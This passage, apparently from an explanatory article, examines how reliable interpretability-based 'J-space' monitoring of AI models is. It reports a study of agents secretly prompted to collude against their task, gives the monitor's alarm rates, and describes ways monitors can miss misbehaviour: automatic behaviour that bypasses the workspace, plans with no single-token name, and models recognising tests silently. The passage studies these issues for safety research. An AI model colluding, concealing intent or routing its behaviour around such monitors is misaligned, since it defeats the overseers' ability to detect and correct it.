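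Checking a sample of the unflagged neurons would not help much. If the researcher examined 10,000 of them at random, they would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding any of the missing ten. In a real model, the researcher would also not know that the total was 50, so after confirming 40 they could not tell whether they had found 80 per cent of the relevant neurons or 8 per cent.

False leads also matter when developers use a map to monitor many models or conversations. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) used the J-lens on AI agents with secret instructions to work together against their assigned task. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents had words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their J-space, as did 33 of 100 agents with honest instructions in the same situations.

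If one agent in 100 were colluding, a monitor with these error rates would flag 86 of the 100 colluders among 10,000 agents, along with 3,267 honest agents, so fewer than 3 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Words related to remorse were a more specific sign, appearing for 51 colluders and 3 honest agents in the study. Using only those words would make about 15 per cent of alarms correct, but the monitor would miss nearly half the colluders. Performance could be worse on agents that decide to collude by themselves, because the study's colluders were prompted to collude and the lens may partly have reflected those instructions.

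A monitor based on the J-space could also miss a behaviour entirely. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour may become automatic and bypass the workspace, just as Claude can continue a Spanish passage without relying on the J-space concept "Spanish". A search that began in the J-space would then be in the wrong place from the second step onward. The lens may also miss a plan whose main idea has no single-token name. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not consider J-space monitoring sufficient on its own.

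Nanda recommends using the J-lens early in an investigation to generate hypotheses. He would not be surprised if it failed to help in a given case, but says that almost no existing interpretability method is more dependable. If it showed signs that a model recognized a test without saying so, he would moderately raise his estimate that the model knew it was being tested, but would want other methods to confirm this.
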